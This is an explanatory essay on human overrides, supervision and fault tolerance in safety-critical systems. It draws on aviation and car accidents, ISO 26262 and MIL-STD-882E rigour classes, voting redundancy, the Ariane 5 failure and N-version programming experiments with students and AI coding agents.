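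One of a human supervisor's tasks is to take over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may no longer be good at controlling the process by hand. Yet a takeover usually happens when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act within seconds can't do this and must decide with very little information.

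The other task is to watch the system. Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She cites Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the British armed forces in the 1940s. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and to report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour session, they missed about one in six double steps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

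Mackworth's observers still caught roughly three-quarters of the signals at the end, so these results do not quite support Bainbridge's word "impossible". But he gave them a signal every two or three minutes on average, while a supervisor whose machine fails once in 100,000 hours might wait a whole career for a failure. No laboratory study can reproduce that wait.

An alarm can replace some of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Control systems can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the system can no longer compensate. Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to tell whether the computer is right. If it uses more data and decides faster than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that failures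 that develop within seconds require an automatic response. If engineers cannot provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they should not build the process.

Her description fits modern cockpits. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, says that airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring systems. In more than half of the 26 accidents that the PARC/CAST group reviewed, investigators had found pilots "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. In about a quarter, the pilots had trusted the automation too much, and more than 60 per cent involved an error in manual flying. Like the 80 per cent figure for human error, these figures come from accidents, so they don't show how often crews supervise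 well. They do suggest what goes wrong when *r* fails, which is largely what Bainbridge predicted.

### Taking over a car

Driving researchers have studied supervisors mostly by measuring takeover time, the time a driver needs to resume control after an alert from the car or an event that requires it. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or other device, or doing a visual task other than driving. Age had no consistent effect.

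Drivers vary greatly in how long they take to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and they took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The driver in the earlier stationary-lorry example had 1.86 seconds before braking became useless. The simulator drivers would have been faster in an emergency, but the slowest would have had to respond about fourteen times as fast to meet that limit.

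For safety, the slow drivers matter more than the average. Suppose a car gives ten seconds' warning, and 98 out of 100 drivers respond within three seconds while the other two need twelve. The average is well under ten seconds, but *r* is at most 0.98. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the analysis of 129 studies, point out that the analysis used average times, whereas collisions come from the outliers. It also measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. These limitations probably make real supervisors look better than they are.

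*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of cars at SAE Levels 2 and 3, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7 per cent reduction in takeover time. At that ratio, a driver who needs two seconds with an alert would need 5.7 seconds without one. But a car can only give an alert if it has detected its own problem. When it misses a problem, the driver has to notice it unaided, and *r* is likely to be lowest in those cases.

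On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber was operating in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second, so that false alarms would not cause hard braking, and relied on the supervisor to act in the meantime. No warning sounded until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

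The supervisor had been streaming a television programme on a phone, had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB thought an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. It blamed the supervisor's inattention but also Uber's poor oversight of its test drivers. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the employees in each car from two to one. Whenever Uber's own system was driving, the company also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in.

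In the formula's terms, Uber accepted a higher λ because it counted on a high *r*, but it did little to make sure that *r* was high. The crash shows that a company can count the same supervisor twice in its safety argument, first to justify a weaker machine and then as an extra layer of protection. One crash doesn't show how often Uber's supervisors failed, since others in the same programme must have intervened successfully many times.

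### When the intervention does the harm

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a cargo Boeing with a crew of two were flying towards each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision avoidance systems, which coordinate by radio, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed these instructions, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people.

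The avoidance systems were working properly, and the two aircraft would very probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed them. The controller could not see the instructions the systems had given the pilots. His own instruction would have been sensible without them, but it undid an avoidance manoeuvre that was already under way. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the avoidance system when it contradicts a controller. This rule reduced μ by taking away part of a human's authority and leaving the machine in charge of the last half-minute.

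Two pilots in the same cockpit can also work against each other. In 2014, the captain of an Australian airliner feared that it was about to exceed its maximum speed and pulled on the controls without announcing that he was taking over. The ATSB found that the first officer, unaware that the captain had taken over, reversed his own input about a second later. The opposing forces triggered the mechanism that separates the two pilots' pitch controls.

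The worst harm from an override in recent aviation was deliberate. On March 24, 2015, the first officer of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The Airbus had no fault and responded to his commands. The captain could not get back in to intervene because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors against hijackers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Training and better displays lower the part of μ that comes from honest mistakes, but not the part that comes from deliberate harm.

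An outsider can also misuse an override. In August 2023, someone without authority broadcast the Polish railways' emergency stop signal by radio, and about 20 trains stopped in the north-west of the country. Nobody was hurt, because a train stopped on its track is usually safe, and the main harm was delay. An emergency stop has to be quick and available to many people to be useful, which also makes it easier to abuse. The result would have been much worse in a system that cannot stop safely at once.

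Even a correct intervention carries some risk. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, for example because it is too fast, pilots should normally abandon it and climb away. In the audits that the PARC/CAST group used, pilots did this in only 3 per cent of unstable approaches, and 98 per cent of these climbs exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the position of the wing flaps. In 87 per cent of the unstable approaches, the aircraft landed within all limits anyway. A pilot who abandoned approaches more readily would avoid some bad landings but would also fly more climbs that exceed a limit. So *r* and μ tend to rise together, and an airline that changes its rules to improve one should expect the other to get somewhat worse.

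### What can be said about *r* and μ

For airline crews, the available numbers at least set an upper limit on μ. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of being in a fatal accident at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per commercial jet passenger flight, or one in five million. This is the residual rate, measured per flight instead of per hour. Neither term in the formula can be negative, so μ for fatal accidents cannot be higher than this rate, even if pilots caused every one of them.

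Even under this assumption, the least favourable to pilots, they would be worth having on today's aircraft if they prevented more than one crash in every five million flights. About a million of those flights have a malfunction that an observer would record as a threat, and preventing a crash on just two of them would be enough. Given cases like the Malaysia Airlines flight, and all that crews do about weather and other traffic, it is hard to believe that they prevent fewer crashes than that.

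The comparison is still a little unfair to automation, because today's airliners were built to need pilots. It doesn't count against an aircraft designed from the start to fly without pilots, but such an aircraft would need to have fewer than one fatal accident in five million flights, with nobody on board to deal with the failures its designers missed.

For cars, there isn't enough data to estimate even a rough limit of this kind. Takeover studies measure how many seconds drivers take to regain control, mostly in simulators, and do not count how many hazardous failures drivers recover from on real roads. Hardly anyone has measured how often drivers cause harm by taking over from a car that was handling the situation correctly. There is even less evidence about the remote staff of driverless fleets, because the companies don't disclose how often staff step in.

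Measuring *r* directly would mean causing failures without warning on ordinary shifts and counting how many the supervisors catch. Nobody can do this responsibly with passengers on board or on a public road. Airlines use simulators instead, but crews in a simulator expect trouble, and trainers told the PARC/CAST group that the manual flying exercises are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's true skill. Trainers also cannot plan exercises for the failures that matter most for *r*, which are the ones nobody has thought of.

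## The argument that automation nobody can correct is the most safety-critical

Nobody has measured how often drivers rescue a partly automated car, yet engineers still have to decide how carefully to build its software. Safety standards handle this by sorting hazards or functions into classes. The stricter the class, the more analysis and testing the developers have to do. One argument puts automation without an override in the strictest class, because nobody can catch its mistakes:

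1. The rigour a function needs depends on how bad the harm could be, how often the system is in a situation where a fault could cause that harm, and how likely it is that someone or something averts the harm once the fault has occurred.
2. An override is the supervisor's means of averting harm. Without one, the supervisor contributes nothing.
3. Other things being equal, a function without an override therefore needs at least as much rigour as the same function with one, and belongs in the strictest class.

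In the last step, the claim of "at least as much rigour" follows from the premises, but the claim of "the strictest class" depends on where a standard sets the boundaries between its classes.

*MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the US military's system safety standard (Smith, 2012), quotes the standard's definition of a safety-critical function as one whose failure leads directly to an accident of catastrophic or critical severity. The definition does not mention overrides, so an autonomous function and a supervised one can be equally safety-critical in the military's sense. The argument is therefore about how much care the developers of each must take.

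### Severity, exposure and controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, follows the first premise closely. Engineers rate each hazard, in each driving situation, on three scales. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce the scales in a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety:

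- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, death or injuries that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0, incredible, to E4, high probability. It is the chance of being in the situation, not the chance of the fault. Driving at high speed on a divided highway is E4 because it takes up more than 10 per cent of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable.

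Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A get the label QM (quality management), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality controls are enough.

A lane centring system steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. If it steers too little on a fast divided highway, the car can leave the road and hit a solid obstacle. This hazard has severity S3 and exposure E4, so its ASIL depends on controllability. It gets ASIL B if drivers can simply correct the error (C1), ASIL C if they can normally correct it (C2), and ASIL D if they can hardly correct it or cannot correct it at all (C3).

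The level in the full table depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The lane centring hazard scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 with a driver who can easily correct it and 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 with nobody who can, so its level rises from B to D without that driver.

Only one of the table's 36 combinations gives D, the strictest level, and it requires C3. A hazard that drivers can normally control therefore never gets D, which supports the argument. But an uncontrollable hazard gets D only if it is also potentially fatal and arises in a common situation. One that can cause only light or moderate injuries gets B at most, even if nobody in the car can control it.

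An annex to the standard gives rough figures for controllability. At C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other people in traffic can avoid the harm. At C2, at least 90 per cent can, and at C3, fewer than 90 per cent can. Controllability is a coarse version of *r*, the share of failures from which a supervisor recovers, and it has the same weakness, which is that engineers usually have to estimate it before anyone has driven the car.

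### The same hazard at different levels of automation

Becker and colleagues applied these scales to a generic lane centring system at each SAE International level from 1 to 5. They rated five hazards in 48 driving situations, which differed in speed, road type, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. For each hazard, they kept the strictest ASIL that any situation produced, as ISO 26262 requires.

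They split Level 2, where the driver supervises, into two cases. Some designs make sure the driver stays engaged, while others allow drivers to stop paying attention. The researchers cite reports of drivers who did this despite the warnings in the owner's manual. They also cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a lane departure warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to refocus on the road.

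| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little, car leaves its lane | B | D | D |
| Steers too much, car leaves its lane | D | D | D |
| Lane centring stops unexpectedly | B | D | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D | D, if a person can take over |
| System obstructs other vehicle systems | B | D | D |

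Four of the five hazards rise from ASIL B to ASIL D partway through Level 2. Before and after the rise, the driver has a steering wheel and a brake pedal and must watch the road. The only difference is whether the car's designers have made sure that the driver does so. Going from there to Level 4, where nobody has to be ready to drive, raises no hazard's ASIL further. The ASIL therefore rises when the override stops being dependable, and a formal override that people cannot be expected to use does not lower it.

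Excessive steering is rated ASIL D even with an attentive driver, presumably because a hard, unintended turn can put the car in the next lane before anyone can correct it. The override gave little protection against this hazard, so removing it changes little.

At Levels 4 and 5, where some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, the researchers found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability. They also gave no credit for backup systems that might catch a lane centring failure, because no regulation required cars to have them. They chose C3, the most conservative rating, so the D's in the last column partly reflect a cautious convention. The table records the judgement of a few analysts about a generic design, and the study carries a notice that its findings are not necessarily NHTSA's own. The study is good evidence of how the standard works, but not of how often such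 cars crash.

Engineers can also overestimate how much protection a human override provides, as they did with the 737 MAX. The designers of a system without an override at least cannot make that mistake.

### Software control categories in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sorts software by how much control it has over the hardware instead of by probability of failure. It does so because engineers can seldom estimate how likely a single software function is to fail, and they cannot take that probability from historical data as they would for hardware.

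Engineers combine one of five software control categories with the severity of the worst accident to get a software criticality index, from 1 (most rigour) to 5 (none). The table's four right-hand columns show the index.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a failure and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
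| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
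| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident could, for example, leave someone with a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they don't have to analyse the code, at index 3 they don't have to analyse the design either, and at index 4 they only have to do safety-specific testing.

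Suppose that software controls an ammunition hoist. If it lowers the load at the wrong moment, it could crush someone to death. If there is no way to detect the error and stop the hoist in time, the software is in category 1 and gets index 1. If the designers add an independent switch that can stop the hoist in time, the software moves to category 2, but its index is still 1 because the accident could still be fatal.

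If the worst outcome were a permanently damaged hand, which counts as critical, the switch would relax the index from 1 to 2, and the developers would not have to do the code analysis. If the worst outcome were a bruise that kept someone off work for a day, the index would be 3 with or without the switch.

The "autonomous" category is at the top, which fits the argument, but it differs from the next category in only one of the four columns. Autonomous software can also get index 3 or 4. Other software can get index 1, including a display if an operator must act on it at once to prevent a death.

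The definition of "autonomous" also differs from that of a system without override. Software is autonomous if no "control entity" can intervene, and the Department of Defense does not require that entity to be a person. Software that nobody can stop may therefore fall in category 2 if an independent machine can stop it. Software stays in category 1 even when a person has a stop button, if there is no time to press it.

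These rules are still current, but they may change. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the most recent version as MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, an amendment concerning harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend revising it as MIL-STD-882F, cancelling it or adopting a civilian standard.

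### Drivers out of the loop and the proposal for a class C4

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, ask how ISO 26262 should treat a car whose driver is out of the loop. They suggest that full autonomy may mean zero controllability. Even an emergency button may not give a passenger full emergency control, and the passenger may be asleep. They also argue that a car cannot rely on a driver who has dropped out of the loop to handle its faults, so if the main system is faulty, something else has to bring the car to a safe state.

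They leave open whether designers may take credit for an independent emergency shutdown system. Their alternative is a new class above C3, called "C4". Some engineers might want such a class for systems that take dangerous actions rather than merely stop working. A driver in the next lane may have a moment to brake if a lane centring system stops working and the car drifts, but not if the system steers hard towards that lane.

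C3 is a wide class, covering both a hazard that 85 per cent of drivers can avoid and one that nobody can avoid. If a manufacturer removes the driver from the first, the share of events that end in harm rises from 15 to 100 per cent, but the ASIL stays the same. The standard is least sensitive to the loss of an override when the override was mediocre, which is probably when many manufacturers will be most tempted to remove it.

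But adding a C4 class would change little for the worst hazards. Under the addition rule, a potentially fatal hazard in a situation of medium exposure (E3) would rise from ASIL C to D. In a common situation (E4), it would score 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, and ISO 26262 has no level for that score. The committee would have to create an ASIL E and specify what it requires of developers beyond ASIL D.

C3 also includes "uncontrollable". Much of what makes an action actively dangerous belongs under severity instead, since steering into oncoming traffic tends to cause a worse crash than drifting onto the hard shoulder. C4 would then only distinguish few rescues from none, and engineers could record that difference with an estimate of *r*, if they had one, without adding another class.

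### Other things are rarely equal

Ranking systems only by whether a human can override them ignores how much harm a failure can do. Nobody can override an airbag during a crash, and one that fires for no reason may kill the driver and perhaps a few people in other cars. A nuclear reactor failure can do far more harm, even with supervisors in the control room. The Chernobyl reactor had a crew on duty when it exploded in 1986.

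Neither standard supports this comparison, because their severity scales do not distinguish one death from thousands. ISO 26262 gives its highest rating, S3, to an accident that may kill one person, and MIL-STD-882E gives its highest rating, catastrophic, to a single death. This matters little for one car but a good deal for a fleet whose vehicles all run the same faulty software.

A defender can reply that the argument is meant only for comparing the same function with and without an override, where severity and exposure stay the same, and not for comparing airbags with reactors. The reply is sound, but it narrows the argument considerably, because designers seldom remove the supervisor and change nothing else. They may also lower the top speed, fence off the track or keep the vehicle out of bad weather.

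Suppose a driverless shuttle with no override moves at walking pace and can cause only light or moderate injuries. Its worst hazard is rated S1, E4 and C3, which adds up to 8 and gives ASIL B. A motorway system with a driver who can normally correct it has a hazard rated S3, E4 and C2, which adds up to 9 and gives ASIL C. The supervised system therefore needs more rigour than the shuttle, so the argument does not support ranking real products by whether they have an override. Designers can use it to identify what protection they lose by removing one, and so what lower speeds, fences or better hardware have to make up for.

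Human overrides can also cause harm when people intervene wrongly, and neither standard's table reduces the credit it gives for human intervention to account for this. In the lane centring study, for example, a bad transfer of control is an ASIL D hazard at Level 3. At Levels 4 and 5 it counts only if a person can take over, so a car with no steering wheel or pedals does not have this hazard. That car has four ASIL D hazards, one fewer than the Level 3 car.

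This count shows that the argument applies to each hazard separately. Removing an override can raise the class of some hazards and eliminate others, and engineers have to add up both effects before they can compare the overall safety of two cars. The count alone doesn't show which car is safer, since the remaining four hazards may be far more common or harder to prevent without a driver.

The Department of Defense also ranks protective measures by effectiveness and puts those that depend on people last. It prefers to eliminate a hazard by design, then to reduce it by changing the design, then to add engineered safety devices, and then to add warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment rank lowest, and the department advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. A supervisor who depends on an alarm and a checklist is therefore one of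 the weaker protections a system can have.

That reduces the risk of removing the supervisor but does not eliminate it, because the stronger measures work only if the designer has foreseen the hazard. When a Malaysia Airlines crew faced a software anomaly in 2005 that their manuals did not cover, only the measure at the bottom of the list worked.

### Who or what else can avert the harm

An override is only one way to avert harm. Under ISO 26262, a hazard can be controllable even when nobody can control the vehicle that causes it, because the standard counts the timely reactions of everyone involved. Becker and colleagues point out that this can include passengers and people near the vehicle. For example, a pedestrian may jump back from a driverless car that fails to stop, and a driver behind it may brake.

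Designers should not rely heavily on pedestrians to avoid a collision. A pedestrian who sees the car may expect it to stop until it is too late to move, and a small child or someone with poor eyesight may not be able to react at all. These people also have not agreed to act as a safety system. Their reactions are most useful against slow and visible failures, such as a shuttle that creeps forward at a stop.

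Another machine may be more dependable. Let *b* be the chance that an automatic backup averts the harm when the supervisor has not. With *r* as before, the chance that the harm goes ahead is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)

This is 0.01 whether the system has only a supervisor who succeeds 99 times in 100 or only a backup that does. A system without an override can therefore be as well protected as one with an excellent supervisor if *b* is high enough. But the estimate of *b*, like that of *r*, has to include common-cause failures.

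Under ISO 26262, a fault's rating can depend on what else still works. In one example from Becker and colleagues, an unintended swerve may get a lower ASIL when the brakes cause it than when the steering does, because a driver can still steer against faulty brakes. In a car without a driver, a second steering system could make that correction. MIL-STD-882E is more explicit, since independent safety mechanisms are enough to take software out of its autonomous category.

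So the absence of a human override does not by itself put the whole system in the strictest class. Designers can add a backup, but they must then build the backup rigorously. Koopman and Wagner recommend a runtime monitor, a simpler program that shuts down the main software when it behaves unsafely. They assign all the safety requirements to the monitor and want engineers to build it by traditional methods for high ASILs. The main software can then be less dependable than the monitor. If neither a person nor a second machine is dependable enough to fill that role, the main software must meet the safety requirements itself.

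This is the best reply to the objection about backups, but it changes the argument. When a system has no override and a hazard is both fatal and common, some part of the system requires the strictest rigour, though not necessarily the part that makes the decisions.

### A ranking of rigour, not of risk

For the same hazard in the same situation, removing a dependable override never lowers the required class and often raises it. In ISO 26262, it can raise the class by two levels. The class may stay the same if the override was not dependable or if a backup works equally well.

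This does not make the system without an override the most dangerous one. The classes determine how much work developers must do to reduce the risk. ISO 26262 aims to leave no unreasonable risk from any hazard, whatever its ASIL. If the process works as intended, a steering function that needed ASIL D should end up about as acceptable as a wiper function that needed a much lower level.

The Department of Defense states that its table of control categories "is not an assessment of risk". It assesses risk with a separate table, which combines severity with the probability of an accident. For example, an autonomous function that could kill someone gets index 1. If its developers do all the required work and their evidence puts the accident in the "improbable" category, generally less than one in a million, the risk is medium. A second function could also kill someone, but it is in category 3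 because something else must complete its commands and there are several independent protections. It therefore gets index 2, and its developers do less work. If its accidents are "occasional", meaning likely to happen sometime in the life of the item, its risk is high, which makes it more dangerous than the first function even though it required less rigour.

The autonomous function keeps its medium rating only if the work behind it is complete. As Smith describes the procedure, engineers start with an identified hazard and its risk, determine the software's control category, look up the index, and check whether the developers have done the tasks that go with it. If they have, the results are used to reassess the risk. If tasks at index 1 are missing, the software's contribution is recorded as high risk, even if nothing has ever gone wrong. The programme manager must then decide whether to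 pay for the missing work or make a formal case for accepting the high risk.

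## Tolerating faults without a human fallback

When no person can step in, other machines have to detect a fault and respond to it. *HR-39*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to make itself safe if it has lost contact with the ground and the crew is incapacitated. The methods NASA lists include redundancy, so that a backup takes over when a part fails, and real-time monitoring, which detects anomalies and triggers an automatic response.

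### Voting among three channels

A channel is a chain of parts, such as a sensor, a computer and its program, that can do a job on its own. If two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three channels, a voter (a simple circuit or program) can go with the majority.

Suppose three channels calculate a car's steering angle as 4.0, 4.1 and 19 degrees. Healthy channels seldom agree exactly because their sensors differ slightly, so the voter takes the middle value, 4.1 degrees. The faulty channel has no effect on the car, and the voter can exclude it from then on. With the two remaining channels, the voter can still detect another fault but can no longer outvote it.

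Let *q* be the probability that a channel fails during a trip. The voter passes on a wrong value if all three channels fail, which has probability *q*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*). The sum is

3*q*² − 2*q*³

If each of three channels fails independently with probability *q* = 10⁻⁴ per trip, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 33 million trips instead of one in 10,000 for a single channel. The voter can also fail. If it has no spare and fails once in a million trips, the system will fail at least that often, however reliable the channels are. On Qantas flight 72, only one of the three air data units was faulty, but the software that chose among their values let the false data through.

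The formula also assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a lightning strike or an error in a program they all run. The shared cause then defeats the voter with probability 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The other 95 per cent of failures defeat it only if they coincide by chance, which adds 3 × (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 170 times the earlier result, and more than 99 per cent of it comes from the shared cause.

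Adding channels hardly helps. With five channels and a majority of three, chance coincidences become negligible at around 10⁻¹¹, but the shared cause keeps the total at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Designers gain more by reducing what the channels have in common. In this example, the shared cause would have to fall to 0.03 per cent of failures to matter as little as chance coincidences. Separate power supplies, cables and locations help with physical causes, but not with an error in a program that every channel runs.

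### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. It had two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the active unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. The unit declared a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The rocket's main computer could not switch to the backup, which had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their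 extreme positions.

The program came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly than Ariane 5 early in its flight. The part that failed aligned the unit before lift-off and had no use afterwards. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error, but protected only four to limit the processor's workload. They reasoned that the other three could not get too large. Nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

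Neither unit had a hardware fault. The board blamed a culture that considered only random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down the failed unit and switch to its spare. The same response to a program error shut down both units. The board also criticised the view that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault", and preferred to assume that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

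One proposal in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best estimate. This would probably have saved Ariane flight 501, since the error arose in a calculation that the flight did not need. The proposal is more doubtful as a general rule, because sending no data is better than sending bad data when a healthy spare is available. Designers have to decide which response is better for each kind of fault, whereas the Ariane specification prescribed the same response to every exception.

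### Separately written programs

The usual remedy is to give each channel a separate design. In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The method is modeled on hardware redundancy, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that design faults, unlike physical wear, may not occur independently.

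Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two US universities to write a program that would decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests of its own before the researchers ran all of them on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

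Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs on which at least two failed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

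About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and each of the shared faults that the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame.

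The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails.

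Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. The table gives figures per million inputs for both experiments and counts a trio as failing whenever at least two of its programs fail. Ron and colleagues report the actual figure for their trios, and the other three trio figures follow from the published counts.

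| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, actual | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures of an average program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of an average trio with voting, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Failures of an average trio with voting, actual | 37 | 131 |

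Voting therefore made the students' programs about 19 times as reliable and the agents' programs three times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, it would have made them at least several hundred times as reliable. The shared part in the earlier formula was about 5 per cent of an average program's failures for the students and 34 per cent for the agents. The 5 per cent matches the assumption above, but one experiment isn't enough to show that it holds generally.

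The agents' average combines two very different groups. More than two-thirds of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, while the rest failed 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. Many of the agents' programs contained the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Voting removed almost all the other errors, but it could not correct this one when two programs in a trio shared it.

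### Whether separate programs are worth the cost

Knight and Leveson advised against using N-version programming in systems that could endanger lives until there was more evidence. Some supporters of the technique attacked their experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. The repetition with AI agents supports Knight and Leveson's main point, since its programs did not fail independently either.

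Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very high reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently. They also argued that arguments from judgement are too weak to justify assuming independence. The table illustrates their point with two groups of programs for the same specification, whose shared parts were 5 and 34 per cent. An engineer could hardly have predicted either number before running a million tests.

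Engineers still use separate programs. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, describes design diversity as the established defence in nuclear power plants, where the main common-cause concern is faults shared by every copy of a program. Supporters can also point out that a 19-fold improvement is large, even if it is far smaller than theory predicted.

The usual objection to writing *N* versions of a program is the price, which Shape of Code puts at around *N* times that of one version. AI agents have made extra versions much cheaper to write, but a manufacturer still has to test each one and maintain it for as long as the system is in service. The money might do more good if spent on better testing of one program or on a backup that works on a different principle.

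Separate programs seem worth developing when the critical part is small and the safety case depends on only a modest gain from them. Using them does not justify multiplying their failure probabilities as if they failed independently. They might not have saved Ariane 5. A second team might have chosen a larger number format, but it would have worked from the same specification, which left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception.

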